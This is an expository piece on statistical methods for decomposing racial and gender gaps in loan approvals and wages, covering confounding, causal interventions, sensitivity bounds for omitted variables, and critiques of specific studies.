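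For a group-blind model, the weighted figures are in principle exact if the auditor predicts group from every input the model uses, because decisions are unrelated to group once those inputs are known. In the example, probabilities based on both income and postcode would reproduce the top row of the table. But census tables don't provide such probabilities, so the auditor needs a sample of applicants whose group is known.

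*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of this kind to predict race partly from the outcome, such as whether someone got the loan. Where the sample has few people from a neighbourhood, the method falls back on the census. It estimated disparities more accurately than the standard method in home loan and voter records. An auditor who borrows the sample from another lender should expect a smaller gain, since the link between race and approval may differ between lenders.

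Inferred group labels also make estimates look more precise than they are. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) simulated samples of 8,000 people in four hidden groups and estimated the differences in outcomes between groups at equal covariates. When the analysis used each person's probabilities of belonging to each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for one of these differences contained the true value in 95 percent of samples. Replacing those probabilities with the person's most likely group made the interval 39 percent narrower, and it then contained the true value in 1 percent of samples. A bootstrap would not reveal the problem, because it would redraw the same mislabelled people.

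Using predicted probabilities of race rather than hard labels does not always give an accurate estimate. Kurbucz also audited income differences by race in the Adult census records, where true race is known. He predicted race from occupation, family relationship, native region and similar details. Hard labels removed more than half of the signal in one contrast between groups and about a tenth in another. But the estimate from intact probabilities was also far off in places, at −0.58 for a contrast whose true value was −0.08. This is probably because occupation directly predicts both income and race, so the regression attributed some of occupation's effect to group. Credit models use many such variables. If even a few hundred applicants have volunteered their race, the auditor should compare the inferred split with the true one among them before relying on it for the rest.

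## When equalising an input would close the explained part

Under the invented lender's original formula, 0.3 + 0.4z − 0.2w (z for a steady income, w for a low-price postcode), income explained 9.2 points of the 16-point gap. We cannot conclude from the decomposition alone that the gap would shrink by 9.2 points if B's applicants had incomes as steady as A's. Baum and Zhou (2023), in *Explaining Disparities at Quantiles*, call the decomposition's counterfactual mean a "descriptive" counterfactual, not a causal one.

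### Changing a file and changing a life

In one experiment that needs only the model, the auditor randomly picks two in five of B's applicants without a steady income, changes that entry in their files to show one, and reruns the formula. The share of steady earners in B's files rises from 50 to 70 percent, the same as in A, and B's approval rate rises from 38 to 46 percent, which narrows the gap by 8.0 points. This result requires no causal assumptions about people, because the formula uses only the file and the auditor left every postcode unchanged.

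If people's actual incomes rose, other entries in their files might change too. Suppose income determines where people live. In B, 75 percent of applicants without a steady income live in low-price postcodes, compared with 45 percent of steady earners. If the new steady earners moved house until they matched the existing ones, the share of B in low-price postcodes would fall from 60 to 54 percent. That would add 1.2 points to B's approval rate, and the gap would shrink by the full 9.2 points.

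Suppose instead that parental wealth affects both income and postcode, and that income has no effect on where anyone lives. Wealthy parents help their children into steady jobs and into homes in better areas. In each group, 80 percent of steady earners and 20 percent of other applicants have wealthy parents. Among applicants with wealthy parents, 1 percent of A and 35 percent of B live in low-price postcodes. Among the rest, the shares are 51 and 85 percent. These figures reproduce the lender's records exactly, with the same incomes, postcodes and approvals in each group. But if B's applicants had A's incomes and their parents' wealth stayed the same, their postcodes would not change, and the gap would shrink by only 8.0 points.

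The regression is identical in both cases. It gives steady earners a 46-point advantage and an explained part of 9.2 points, and a larger sample would not show which story is true. Parental wealth is a *confounder*, a cause shared by the covariate and the outcome. The error is small because the lender gives income so much direct weight. If the lender dropped income from the formula and kept the postcode penalty, income would still explain 1.2 points of the gap, but in the parental-wealth story equalising incomes would close none of the gap.

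Knowing the decision rule makes confounding easier to deal with. An unrecorded talent may affect pay directly in a wage study, but a confounder can affect a model's decision only through the model's inputs, so the auditor needs to work out which inputs would change together.

Equalising incomes can raise approvals by more than it raises repayment. Suppose steady earners are 40 percentage points more likely to repay than other applicants with similar postcodes, but income causes only half of that difference. Giving group B's applicants group A's incomes would then raise their approval rate by 8 points and their repayment rate by only 4. A lender that refitted its formula to the new repayment records would give income less weight, and part of the approval gap could return.

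### Four interventions on one wage gap

Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, work through this problem with American wages. Roland Fryer had found that controlling for scores on a test taken in youth reduced the log wage gap between Black and white men by 72 percent. This suggested that better schooling could close most of the gap, but Fryer had not adjusted for childhood circumstances, and the test scores might partly have been a proxy for family poverty.

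Jackson and VanderWeele used the same survey, which followed men aged 14 to 22 in 1979. In the 2006–07 data, the gap in log wages was −0.41, so Black men earned about a third less than white men. Almost half of the Black men had grown up in poverty, compared with a tenth of the white men. The two groups' average test scores differed by about one standard deviation.

Jackson and VanderWeele's causal diagram has arrows from history, meaning events such as slavery and the Jim Crow laws, to both race and childhood circumstances. Circumstances affect test scores and wages, and test scores affect wages. Race also affects test scores, for instance when schools put Black pupils in less demanding classes, and it affects wages through every route the diagram doesn't show. Jackson and VanderWeele consider four interventions that would each break some of these links.

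| Route from race to wages | Equalise circumstances | Equalise scores at equal circumstances | Equalise both | Equalise scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History → circumstances → wages | closed | open | closed | open |
| History → circumstances → scores → wages | closed | open | closed | closed |
| Race → scores → wages | open | closed | closed | closed |
| Race → wages | open | open | open | open |

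Two assumptions connect the diagram to the data. A1 is that, among people of the same race, gender and age, no unmeasured factor affects both childhood circumstances and the outcome. A2 is that, among people who also had the same childhood circumstances, no unmeasured factor affects both test scores and the outcome.

Let A be the white men and B the Black men, and write $s$ for circumstances and $t$ for test scores. As before, $m_B$ is the average outcome in B at given values of these variables, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of each group with those values. Among men of the same age, the average log wage of Black men after each intervention would be:

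| Intervention | New average for Black men | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Equalise circumstances | $\sum_s m_B(s)\,p_A(s)$ | A1 |
| Equalise scores at equal circumstances | $\sum_t m_B(s,t)\,p_A(t \mid s)$, for each $s$ | A2 |
| Equalise both | $\sum_{s,t} m_B(s,t)\,p_A(s,t)$ | A1, A2 |
| Equalise scores alone | $\sum_{s,t} m_B(s,t)\,p_A(t)\,p_B(s)$ | A2 |

Subtracting the white men's average gives the gap that would remain. With linear models, three regressions are enough. Let $\delta_0$ be the racial gap in log wages at equal age, $\delta_1$ the gap after adding circumstances to the regression, and $\delta_2$ the gap after adding test scores as well. Let $\lambda_1$ be the slope on circumstances before adding test scores, and $\lambda_2$ the slope afterwards.

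| Intervention | Remaining gap | Initial gap | Estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalise circumstances | $\delta_1$ | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% |
| Equalise scores at equal circumstances | $\delta_2$ | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% |
| Equalise both | $\delta_2$ | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% |
| Equalise scores alone | $\delta_2 + (\lambda_2/\lambda_1)(\delta_0 - \delta_1)$ | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% |

The last formula starts from the gap that remains when both are equal and adds back the part that unequal childhoods would still cause. The ratio $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ is the share of the effect of circumstances that does not pass through test scores. It is roughly a quarter here, so the formula adds back about a quarter of the 0.11 associated with circumstances.

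Jackson and VanderWeele conclude that equalising test scores alone would be nearly as effective as equalising both, but the estimate for test scores alone is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.10, twice that for the other interventions, and the 95 percent interval for the remaining gap runs from about −0.34 to 0.06. The reduction could therefore be anywhere from less than a fifth of the gap to all of it. Jackson and VanderWeele also note that their measures of childhood circumstances left out parental occupation, among other things.

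Confounding by the measured circumstances mattered little for wages. Jackson and VanderWeele found that equalising test scores would reduce the gap by 66 percent when they adjusted for those circumstances, and by 69 percent when they repeated Fryer's method without the adjustment. The choice of which input to equalise mattered much more. Equalising years of education instead would close only 27 percent of the gap, perhaps because Black and white men differed less in years of education than in test scores. A report that attributed a percentage of the gap to "education" would have to specify whether it meant years of education or test scores.

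### Adjusting for a confounder without equalising it

The formulas for equalising both variables and for equalising scores alone use the same function, $m_B(s,t)$. To estimate it, the analyst compares Black men who had similar childhoods but different test scores. This adjusts for confounding, so the analyst does not attribute the effects of family income to test scores. The formula for equalising both variables then averages the function over the white men's childhoods, $p_A(s)$, while the formula for equalising scores alone averages it over the Black men's own, $p_B(s)$. An analyst can therefore adjust for childhood poverty without assuming that a policy would eliminate it.

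Mediation analysis, the usual method in epidemiology, does not separate these steps. It compares Black and white men with the same childhood circumstances, which corresponds to the second intervention. It starts from a gap of −0.30 instead of −0.41 because it has already excluded the part associated with unequal childhoods. The intervention it describes is also modest, because it would give poor Black children the test scores of equally poor white children, which are low too.

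Equalising years of education among men with the same childhood circumstances would leave a gap of −0.26, while equalising education alone would leave −0.30. Reading −0.26 as the result of an education policy would be misleading, because that figure also includes the effect of equalising childhood circumstances.

The invented lender's figures show the same difference if parental wealth determines both income and postcode. In this scenario, 62 percent of A's applicants and 50 percent of B's have wealthy parents.

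| Change for B's applicants | Approval rate in B | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 16.0 |
| A's parental wealth | 42.1% | 11.9 |
| A's incomes | 46.0% | 8.0 |
| A's incomes and parental wealth | 47.2% | 6.8 |

The intervention in the last row closes 9.2 points of the gap, the same as the explained part when income is the only covariate. That decomposition gave the effect of changing applicants' parents as well as their incomes. An auditor with data on parental wealth could add it to the regression, which would reduce the advantage of a steady income from 46 to 40 points. Multiplying 40 points by the 20-point difference in incomes would give the correct 8.0 points.

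### When a decomposition gives the effect of an intervention

Jackson and VanderWeele prove that an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition can produce all four of their results if the data include every confounder. When childhood circumstances are the only covariate, the explained part is the effect of equalising circumstances. When test scores are included as well, the whole explained part is the effect of equalising both, and the contribution of test scores is the effect of equalising scores alone.

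The contribution of circumstances in that second regression is not the effect of equalising them, because the regression compares people with the same test scores and so leaves out whatever circumstances do to wages through test scores. The lender's split by input has the same problem. Income contributes 8.0 points when postcode is also a covariate, which is correct if parental wealth determines postcode but too low if income does. A covariate's contribution is the effect of equalising it only if the regression includes its confounders and excludes its consequences.

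Suppose an analyst wants to equalise college attendance, and childhood circumstances affect school grades, which affect both college attendance and pay. Grades then confound the effect of college attendance on pay and are also a consequence of childhood circumstances. Jackson and VanderWeele warn that neither their linear formulas nor the ordinary decomposition works here if the analyst also wants to change childhood circumstances, and they provide more general formulas.

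For a causal question, the reference group should be the one whose circumstances would change, so all four formulas use $m_B$, the relationship in group B. B's workers in the wage example could therefore gain at most 3 dollars an hour from more experience, not 4. Studies of discrimination usually value the differences at the advantaged group's rates, which is the wrong choice for predicting what an intervention on B would achieve.

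### Direct and indirect effects of group membership

Mediation analysis in its full form treats group membership itself as a cause and divides its effect by route. Didden (2024), in *Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework*, compares this with more modest alternatives. Let $Z(g)$ be the covariate value a person would have as a member of group $g$, and let $Y(g,z)$ be the outcome the person would have as a member of $g$ with covariate value $z$. The total effect of belonging to A instead of B then splits into

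$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(A,Z(A)) - Y(A,Z(B))\big]}_{\text{natural indirect effect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(A,Z(B)) - Y(B,Z(B))\big]}_{\text{natural direct effect}}.$$

This resembles the Oaxaca-Blinder formula with A as the reference group, but its terms are much harder to estimate. $Y(A,Z(B))$ is the outcome a person would have as a member of A with the income they would have had as a member of B. Nobody can observe this outcome, even in an experiment, because a person can't belong to both groups at once. An analyst therefore needs an assumption to estimate it, and the usual one fails when group membership affects a confounder of income and the outcome, such as the neighbourhood where someone grew up.

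*Interventional effects* avoid that assumption. The analyst assigns each person a random draw from the incomes that people with a similar background would have as members of B, rather than the income that person would have as a member of B. A trial could in principle assign incomes this way.

Didden reports an objection by Miles, who showed that an interventional indirect effect can be positive even if group membership affects nobody's outcome through the covariate. Suppose half of all people would have a steady job in a family firm as members of A and no steady income as members of B. As members of A, they would also have the firm's guarantee, so lenders would approve them whatever their income. In the other half, lenders approve only people with a steady income. Half of these people have one, and group makes no difference to who does. So nobody in either half gains approval because group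 changed their income.

In the whole population, 75 percent of people would have a steady income if they were members of A, and 25 percent would if they were members of B. Replacing random income draws from one distribution with draws from the other changes the approval rate by 50 points among people whose income affects the decision, and by 25 points overall. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 25 points, although the true indirect effect is zero for every person.

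Didden notes that such cases may be rare. One can rule them out by assuming either that group affects no confounder of the covariate and the outcome, or that any confounder it does affect does not alter the covariate's effect. But under either assumption, the same formula also estimates the natural indirect effect, so the interventional version has no practical advantage as a measure of mediation. It is still useful for predicting the effect of changing the income distribution.

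For that purpose, Didden recommends a version that starts from the observed gap, as Jackson and VanderWeele's does. The analyst must have measured the confounders of the covariates and the outcome in the group whose covariates would change, but needs no assumptions about the effect of group membership. Using 2017 data on Western Germany, Didden estimates that the gender gap in log hourly wages would shrink by up to 86 percent if women and men had the same distribution of ten characteristics, including education, experience and features of their jobs. Full-time employment and work experience mattered most. The estimate depends on full-time work and pay having no unmeasured common cause, which is doubtful because people decide how much to work partly based on what they could earn.

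### What wage decompositions assume

Many wage studies make similar assumptions without stating them. *Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps* (Huber, 2015) shows that conventional decompositions, whether linear or not, are equivalent to a mediation analysis with a model that is probably too simple. Sex and ethnicity are settled by birth and may partly determine a person's later education, occupation and experience, so controlling for these later variables can introduce confounding.

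For example, suppose girls need more determination than boys to become engineers, because fewer people encourage them. Women who become engineers will then be more determined, on average, than their male colleagues. If determination also raises pay, a comparison of male and female engineers will understate how much less employers pay women for the same determination. Girls and boys may have been equally determined at birth, but controlling for occupation creates a difference between the groups being compared.

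Huber and Solovyeva (2020), in *On the Sensitivity of Wage Gap Decompositions*, applied five methods with different assumptions about such problems to the gender wage gap in the American survey that Jackson and VanderWeele used. The explained and unexplained parts generally varied across methods, and they also depended on how the analysis defined workers' characteristics, for instance whether it used only current values. Huber and Solovyeva advise caution in basing policy on such decompositions.

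Analysts who reject a causal reading of their results still face some of these choices. *Decomposing mental health inequities* includes a sensitivity check that leaves out limiting illness, because illness may lie on the path from social position to mental health. Across all the paper's sensitivity checks, the explained share of the gap ranged from 38 to 91 percent on one of its two measures.

### The gap-closing estimand

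Lundberg (2024), in *The Gap-Closing Estimand*, proposes a simpler target for research on inequality. The *gap-closing estimand* is how much a gap between groups would close if an intervention equalised some treatment, such as access to college. Race or gender defines the groups, but only college is a treatment. The intervention could give one group the other's distribution of the treatment, or give everyone the same treatment.

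When a treatment has different effects in the two groups, the result of equalising it depends on how it is equalised, so the policy has to be specified. In the lender's other formula, 0.3 + 0.4z − 0.2zw, a low-price postcode counts against only applicants with a steady income. Income and postcode were unrelated within each group in that example, and the gap was 11.2 points. If B's applicants had A's incomes, 5.6 points would remain. If everyone had a steady income, 8.0 points would remain, because the postcode penalty would then apply to everyone in a low-price postcode. If nobody had a steady income, the gap would vanish.

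| Quantity | What it measures | Treats group as a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural indirect effect | Effect of group on each person's outcome through the covariate, averaged | Yes |
| Interventional indirect effect | Effect of redrawing covariates from the distribution people would have in the other group | Yes |
| Reduction in the observed gap | Change in the gap if B had A's distribution of the covariate | No |
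| Gap-closing estimand | Change in the gap if an intervention equalised a treatment | No |

In a 2020 preprint, Lundberg also separates a local intervention, on a random sample of people, from a global one, on the whole population, and the global one is harder to study. If a charity found steady jobs for a hundred of B's applicants, rents and the lender's formula would stay the same. If every applicant in B who lacked a steady income found one, rents might rise and the lender might refit its model. Survey data mostly come from a world without such large changes, so they are a better guide to the effect of helping a hundred applicants.

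A trial of a real programme can test these predictions. *Measuring Changes in Disparity Gaps* (2022) starts from the identity that the change in a gap after a treatment equals the difference between the treatment's effects in the two groups. If a randomised trial of job support raised approval rates by 3 points in A and 7 points in B, offering it to everyone would narrow the gap by 4 points. Researchers could estimate both effects from the trial without deciding whether group membership is a cause.

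### Can race or sex be a cause?

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether race and sex can be causes. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland argued that there is "no causation without manipulation". By that rule, statements about the effects of race or sex have no clear meaning, because no one can assign them to a person. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, and several philosophers reply that something can be a cause even if we cannot change it. Clark and Madelyn Glymour titled a 2014 commentary "Race and Sex Are Causes".

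Some effects of group are easier to define than others. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* mentions experiments that vary the race reported on a job application or attached to a fictitious patient. These measure how people respond to perceived race, as in the résumé experiment of Bohren and colleagues. Likewise, if a model reads group, the effect of the group entry on its decision is well defined, even if one doubts that the effect of having been born Black or female is.

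VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) interpreted regressions without settling the dispute. They read the racial gap that remains after adjusting for childhood circumstances as the gap that would remain if Black and white children had the same distribution of circumstances. The analyst intervenes on circumstances and uses race only to group people. *Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2021) takes the same approach. It accepts that an effect of race or gender is conceivable but does not estimate one, because these characteristics are essentially impossible to modify. It treats the initial gap as descriptive and estimates only the effect of changing a risk factor.

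Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object even to this. Their main example is graduate admissions in the 1970s at Berkeley, which admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. The gap largely vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Pearl's diagram of the case has one arrow directly from sex to admission and one path through choice of department. The analyst holds department fixed to isolate the direct arrow.

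Holding an input fixed makes sense only if the causal diagram is *modular*, meaning that one arrow can change without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this for sex. They argue that men's greater tendency to study mathematics is part of what sex means as a social status, rather than an effect of a separate trait called sex, much as Sunday Mass is part of what being Catholic means. If all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a synagogue instead, it would be odd to treat "Catholic" as the same category with one effect removed.

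They apply the objection directly to giving the Black population the white population's distribution of family and neighbourhood circumstances. Race would mean something different in such a world, so its remaining "effect" there would not necessarily show whether a practice discriminates in ours.

The argument about changed meanings is strongest against global interventions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can reject the pope's infallibility without changing what Catholicism is. Similarly, a hundred new jobs for B's applicants would not change what it means to belong to B. A group-blind model also weakens the objection, because its decisions depend only on its inputs. Even a large change in the social meaning of group could affect them only by changing the inputs or leading the lender to change the model.

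They are right that the −0.11 remaining after Jackson and VanderWeele equalise both childhood circumstances and test scores does not measure how much employers discriminate, and that the part that disappears is not necessarily free of discrimination. But Jackson and VanderWeele wanted to find out where policy could reduce the gap, and for that purpose it is reasonable to ask what would happen if test scores changed, even if the answer doesn't establish who is to blame.

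### What the analyst still has to assume

Intervening only on the covariate does not require treating group as a cause, but it still requires the usual conditions for a causal claim. Jackson sets these out for blood-pressure treatment. Among Black patients, there must be no unmeasured confounding between treatment and outcome. Every level of treatment that the intervention would assign must already occur among Black patients with similar characteristics. A patient's outcome must also be the same whether a given treatment came about naturally or through the intervention.

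The last condition, which statisticians call consistency, is easy to overlook. Nobody can hand out test scores the way doctors prescribe treatment. Drilling pupils in the test's question types might raise their scores without raising their later wages, while a better school might raise both. Didden acknowledges that the interventions in the German study are hypothetical in this sense, since the study doesn't specify who would carry them out or how. "A steady income" is just as vague, because it could mean a permanent job or a monthly grant, and a lender's software might recognise only one of them.

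For the hypothetical lender, the auditor must also find out whether people who gained a steady income would move house, because that determines whether the figure is 8.0 or 9.2 points. Postcode data for people whose incomes had recently changed would help. A later check could show how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to change the answer.

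## How far unmeasured causes could change the answer

Regulators and researchers outside a lender usually work from incomplete records. A factor missing from those records, such as applicants' cash reserves, may account for part of the gap that their decomposition leaves unexplained. They can't measure that factor's influence, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to account for a given share of the unexplained gap.

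### The omitted-variable formula

Let $u$ be the variable missing from the records. With A as the reference group, leaving it out raises the unexplained part by

$$\sum_z p_B(z) \sum_u m_A(z,u)\,\big[p_A(u \mid z) - p_B(u \mid z)\big].$$

This has the same form as the remainder of 6.8 points that appeared when the auditor of the invented lender left out postcode. If each unit of $u$ raises the average outcome in A by the same amount, $\gamma$, at every $z$, the expression simplifies to

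$$\gamma \times \sum_z p_B(z)\,\big[\bar u_A(z) - \bar u_B(z)\big],$$

where $\bar u_A(z)$ is the average of $u$ among A's members with covariates $z$. The bias is the omitted variable's effect times its group difference at equal covariates.

Suppose loan officers at a second lender approve 5 percentage points more of A's applicants than of B's at equal income and credit score. The officers also look at cash reserves, which the records leave out. Having reserves raises the chance of approval by 25 points. At equal income and credit score, 60 percent of A's applicants have reserves, compared with 48 percent of B's. Reserves then account for 25 × 0.12 = 3 points of the gap, leaving 2 points unexplained.

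For reserves to account for all 5 points of the gap, they would have to be 20 points more common in A or raise approval by about 42 points. The relevant difference in reserves is the one that remains between applicants with equal income and credit scores, because those covariates already account for some of the raw difference. Omitting reserves can also understate the gap. If reserves were 8 points more common in B at equal covariates, the gap at equal reserves would be 7 points instead of 5.

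### Bounding the bias

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend this reasoning to flexible models, in which an omitted variable may have different effects on different people. They wrote the formula for causal effects, but one version has the same mathematical form as the unexplained part:

$$|\text{bias}| = |\rho| \times C_Y \times C_D \times S.$$

The auditor can estimate $S$ from the data. It grows with the variation in outcomes that the covariates leave over, and with the difference between the groups' covariates. The other three terms describe the omitted variable:

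- $C_Y^2$ is the share of the leftover variation in outcomes that it would account for.
- $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which knowing it would raise the average odds of belonging to B. If the variable separates the groups well, some people's odds become very high and pull up the average.
- $\rho$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the errors it causes in predicting outcomes line up with the errors it causes in predicting group.

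We can test this on the invented lender, because its true bias is known. When the auditor decomposes approval probabilities with income as the only covariate, postcode accounts for all the leftover variation, so $C_Y$ is 1. Adding postcode raises the average odds of belonging to B from 1.10 to 1.51, so $C_D$ is 0.61. $S$ is 0.177. The bias would be 10.8 points if $\rho$ were 1, but $\rho$ is 0.63, so the bias is 6.8 points. An auditor who judged postcode's strength correctly but assumed that $\rho$ was 1 would therefore allow for too much bias.

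Nobody knows these values for an unmeasured variable, so Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest benchmarking. The analyst drops an observed covariate, measures how much predictive power this loses for the outcome and for group, and assumes that the unmeasured variable is at most some fraction as strong as that covariate.

Chernozhukov and colleagues use the example of the 401(k), a retirement savings plan offered by American employers. People eligible for one had $19,559 more in financial assets than other people, but only about $9,000 more after adjustment for income, age and other covariates. Unrecorded differences between employers might account for the rest. In the worst case, these differences could overturn the result if they were as strong as income, but not if they were a quarter as strong. The researchers think it implausible that such employer differences matter as much as income when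 people choose jobs, and the benchmark depends on that judgement.

They also report a *robustness value* of 5.4 percent. An omitted variable that accounts for less than this share of the leftover variation in both eligibility and assets cannot make the confidence interval include zero. This assumes that $\rho$ is 1, although none of their observed covariates had a $\rho$ above one half.

### A benchmark for desired wages

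*Gender gap in the desired wages* (Fukai, Kawata and colleagues, 2025) used benchmarking on data from 2.9 million people who looked for full-time work through Japan's public employment offices in 2019. Each person had to give the lowest monthly pay they would accept. Women asked for 17.6 percentage points less than men. Matching on age, region, desired occupation and month of registration reduced this gap only to 14.8 points. Desired occupation accounted for 3.5 points and region for 0.5, while age offset 1.2 points.

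The researchers had no data on education, skills or work experience. They calculate that unobserved factors about one third as important as occupation could account for the whole unexplained part of the gap. Elsewhere they wrongly describe the unexplained part itself as a third of occupation's contribution. Occupation contributes 14.8 points, which is more than four times the unexplained 3.5.

Omitted factors only a third as strong as occupation could account for all 14.8 points, much more of the gap than occupation does, because the calculation presumably assumes that $\rho$ is 1. The benchmark measures strength by how well a variable predicts wages and gender. If the omitted factors had the same $\rho$ as occupation, they would account for only a little over 1 point. The one-third figure therefore shows that the 14.8 points could disappear, but doesn't show that this is likely.

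Work experience may still be an important unmeasured cause, since it accounted for more than half of the pay gap in the American data of Fortin and colleagues. But Fukai and colleagues expected career breaks to matter less in childcare, nursing and care because these jobs require qualifications, and women seeking such work still asked for about 9 points less than men seeking the same kinds of work.

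### The New York mortgage paper

Rajamanickam (2026), in the working paper *Decomposing Discrimination*, makes the bolder claim that the direct effect of race it estimates is a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. The data cover 89,465 applications for home purchase loans in New York State in 2022, 82,721 from white applicants and 6,744 from Black applicants. Lenders denied 9.5 percent of the white applicants and 17.0 percent of the Black applicants, a gap of 7.5 points. The main analysis uses a random sample of 30,000 applications and puts the total effect of race at 7.9 points. It attributes 6.1 of these points, or 77 percent, to four financial mediators: debt relative to income, loan size relative to property value, income and credit score. The other 1.9 points are the direct effect.

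These are the interventional effects described in the previous section. Rajamanickam claims to identify them even if unmeasured factors, such as inherited wealth, affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. That would be remarkable, because this kind of confounding is the main obstacle to a causal reading.

The proof replaces an unobservable quantity with a regression in four steps. Let $Y(g,z)$ be the decision an applicant would receive as a member of group $g$ with financial profile $z$, and let $c$ be background characteristics such as neighbourhood.

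1. It replaces $\mathbb{E}[Y(g,z) \mid c]$ with $\mathbb{E}[Y(g,z) \mid g,c]$. This is valid if group is unrelated to these potential decisions among people with the same background, which the paper assumes.
2. It replaces $\mathbb{E}[Y(g,z) \mid g,c]$ with the regression $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid g,z,c]$. The paper justifies this by consistency, meaning that the decision an applicant actually received is $Y(g,z)$ for that person's own group and profile.
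3. It estimates how common each financial profile is in each group. This is valid under the paper's assumptions.
4. It inserts the results of the second and third steps into the definitions of the direct and indirect effects.

The second step is wrong. Consistency gives only $\mathbb{E}[Y(g,z) \mid g,z,c] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid g,z,c]$, which averages over people who actually have profile $z$. The left-hand side in the second step averages over everyone in the group with the same background. The two are equal if people who have that profile would fare no better or worse with it than the others would. An unmeasured common cause of profile and decision generally breaks this condition, and the paper's causal diagram contains one. An earlier proposition in the paper shows that the standard assumption fails because of that common cause.

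A third invented lender shows what can go wrong when the auditor cannot see one of the lender's inputs, in this case parental wealth. The lender approves applicants with a probability of 0.3, plus 0.2 if they have low debt and 0.4 if their parents are wealthy, and it ignores group. Half of each group has wealthy parents. In group A, 80 percent of applicants have low debt, whether or not their parents are wealthy. In group B, 75 percent of those with wealthy parents have low debt, compared with 25 percent of the rest.

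| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with low debt | 80% | 50% |
| Approved, low debt | 70% | 80% |
| Approved, high debt | 50% | 40% |
| Approved, all applicants | 66% | 60% |

Debt accounts for the whole 6-point gap, because low debt is 30 points more common in A and raises approval by 20 points. But the paper's formula applies B's approval rates to A's debts, which gives 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72 percent. This attributes 12 points to debt and gives a direct effect of 6 points in B's favour. The result is wrong because most of B's low-debt applicants have wealthy parents, compared with half of A's. If the lender took 6 points off the approval probability of everyone in B, the formula would show no direct effect. With other numbers, it could show discrimination where there was none.

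The proof that 1.9 points is a lower bound has a separate flaw. It relies on Jensen's inequality, which applies to convex functions, but the paper assumes only that more financial distress never lowers the chance of denial. A function can meet that condition without being convex.

Rajamanickam includes a sensitivity check, the E-value. To remove the direct effect, an unmeasured confounder would have to be associated with race and with denial by a risk ratio of at least 1.68 each. The paper suggests that values well above 2 indicate robustness. The 95 percent interval for the direct effect runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points, and the same formula gives an E-value of only about 1.1 for its lower end. The check covers confounding between race and denial but not between finances and denial, which is where the proof fails.

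### A credit score that is not in the data

The records come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which collects them under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). To protect applicants' privacy, the public files omit the credit score and the result from the automated underwriting system, and give many debt-to-income ratios only as ranges (CFPB, *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data*, 2019).

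Rajamanickam estimated each applicant's credit score quintile from the interest rate if the loan went ahead, and from the lender's stated reasons if it was denied. This means the estimated score, a supposed cause of the decision, was partly based on the decision itself. The denial reasons listed in the CFPB's *lar data fields v1* include debt-to-income ratio, collateral and insufficient cash, which reveal little about someone's credit score. Interest rates are also a poor substitute because lenders may treat groups differently when setting them.

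The resulting error depends on whether the lender denied the loan, so it is not classical measurement error, as the paper describes it. Classical error, which is unrelated to the outcome, would probably make the indirect effect look too small, but the direction of this error is unknown. It could make credit scores look more important than they are, so the 1.6 points that the paper assigns to them are especially doubtful.

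The split may be roughly accurate as a description. Bhutta and colleagues, who had actual credit scores, also found a difference of about 2 points at equal recorded risk. But the New York paper equates its 1.9 points with disparate treatment, and a regression residual cannot establish intent.

### Using whole career histories

Collecting more information is better than guessing how much the missing information matters, but detailed records are hard to use. Wage studies usually reduce a career to a few summaries, such as years of experience and current occupation. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (Vafa, Athey and Blei, 2024) tried to use the whole sequence of jobs. A foundation model is trained on a large general dataset and then adapted to a particular task. The paper's model, CAREER, had been trained on about 24 million online résumés to predict people's next jobs. The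 researchers adapted it to an American survey with 91,391 observations from 1990 to 2019.

CAREER compresses each history into a list of numbers, which can bring back omitted-variable bias. A model trained only to predict wages may discard details that add little to its predictions overall but differ sharply between men and women. Vafa and colleagues show that the resulting bias is the average product of two errors, one in the expected wage and one in the odds of being a woman. The formula of Chernozhukov and colleagues has the same structure.

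They propose three ways to adapt the model. Two train it to predict both wages and gender, so that it keeps details related to both. The third trains it to directly predict the difference between men's and women's wages. In simulations that combined real job histories with invented wages and group labels, the true unexplained gap was known, and all three methods estimated it more accurately than ordinary training did.

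| Adjustment | Women's wages as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Usual summaries, linear regression | 88.6% |
| Full history, alternating between wage and gender training | 90.4% |
| Full history, joint wage and gender training | 90.7% |
| Full history, training on the wage difference | 93.4% |

Using full histories reduces the unexplained gap from 11.4 percent to between 6.6 and 9.6 percent, depending on the method. This 3-point spread is a better guide to the uncertainty than the standard errors, which are about 0.1 points and are calculated with the trained model held fixed.

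Managers who used to be computer scientists or engineering technicians are one group that the usual summaries miss. They earn more than other managers, and 83 percent of them are men, so leaving out their earlier jobs makes the unexplained gap look larger. Vafa and colleagues suggest that these managers may have different skills or do work that the occupational codes do not distinguish from other management.

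In the same example, a more detailed history is not always a better covariate. If women had a harder time entering engineering, adjusting for an engineering career would introduce included-variable bias, and more data on careers would make that bias worse.

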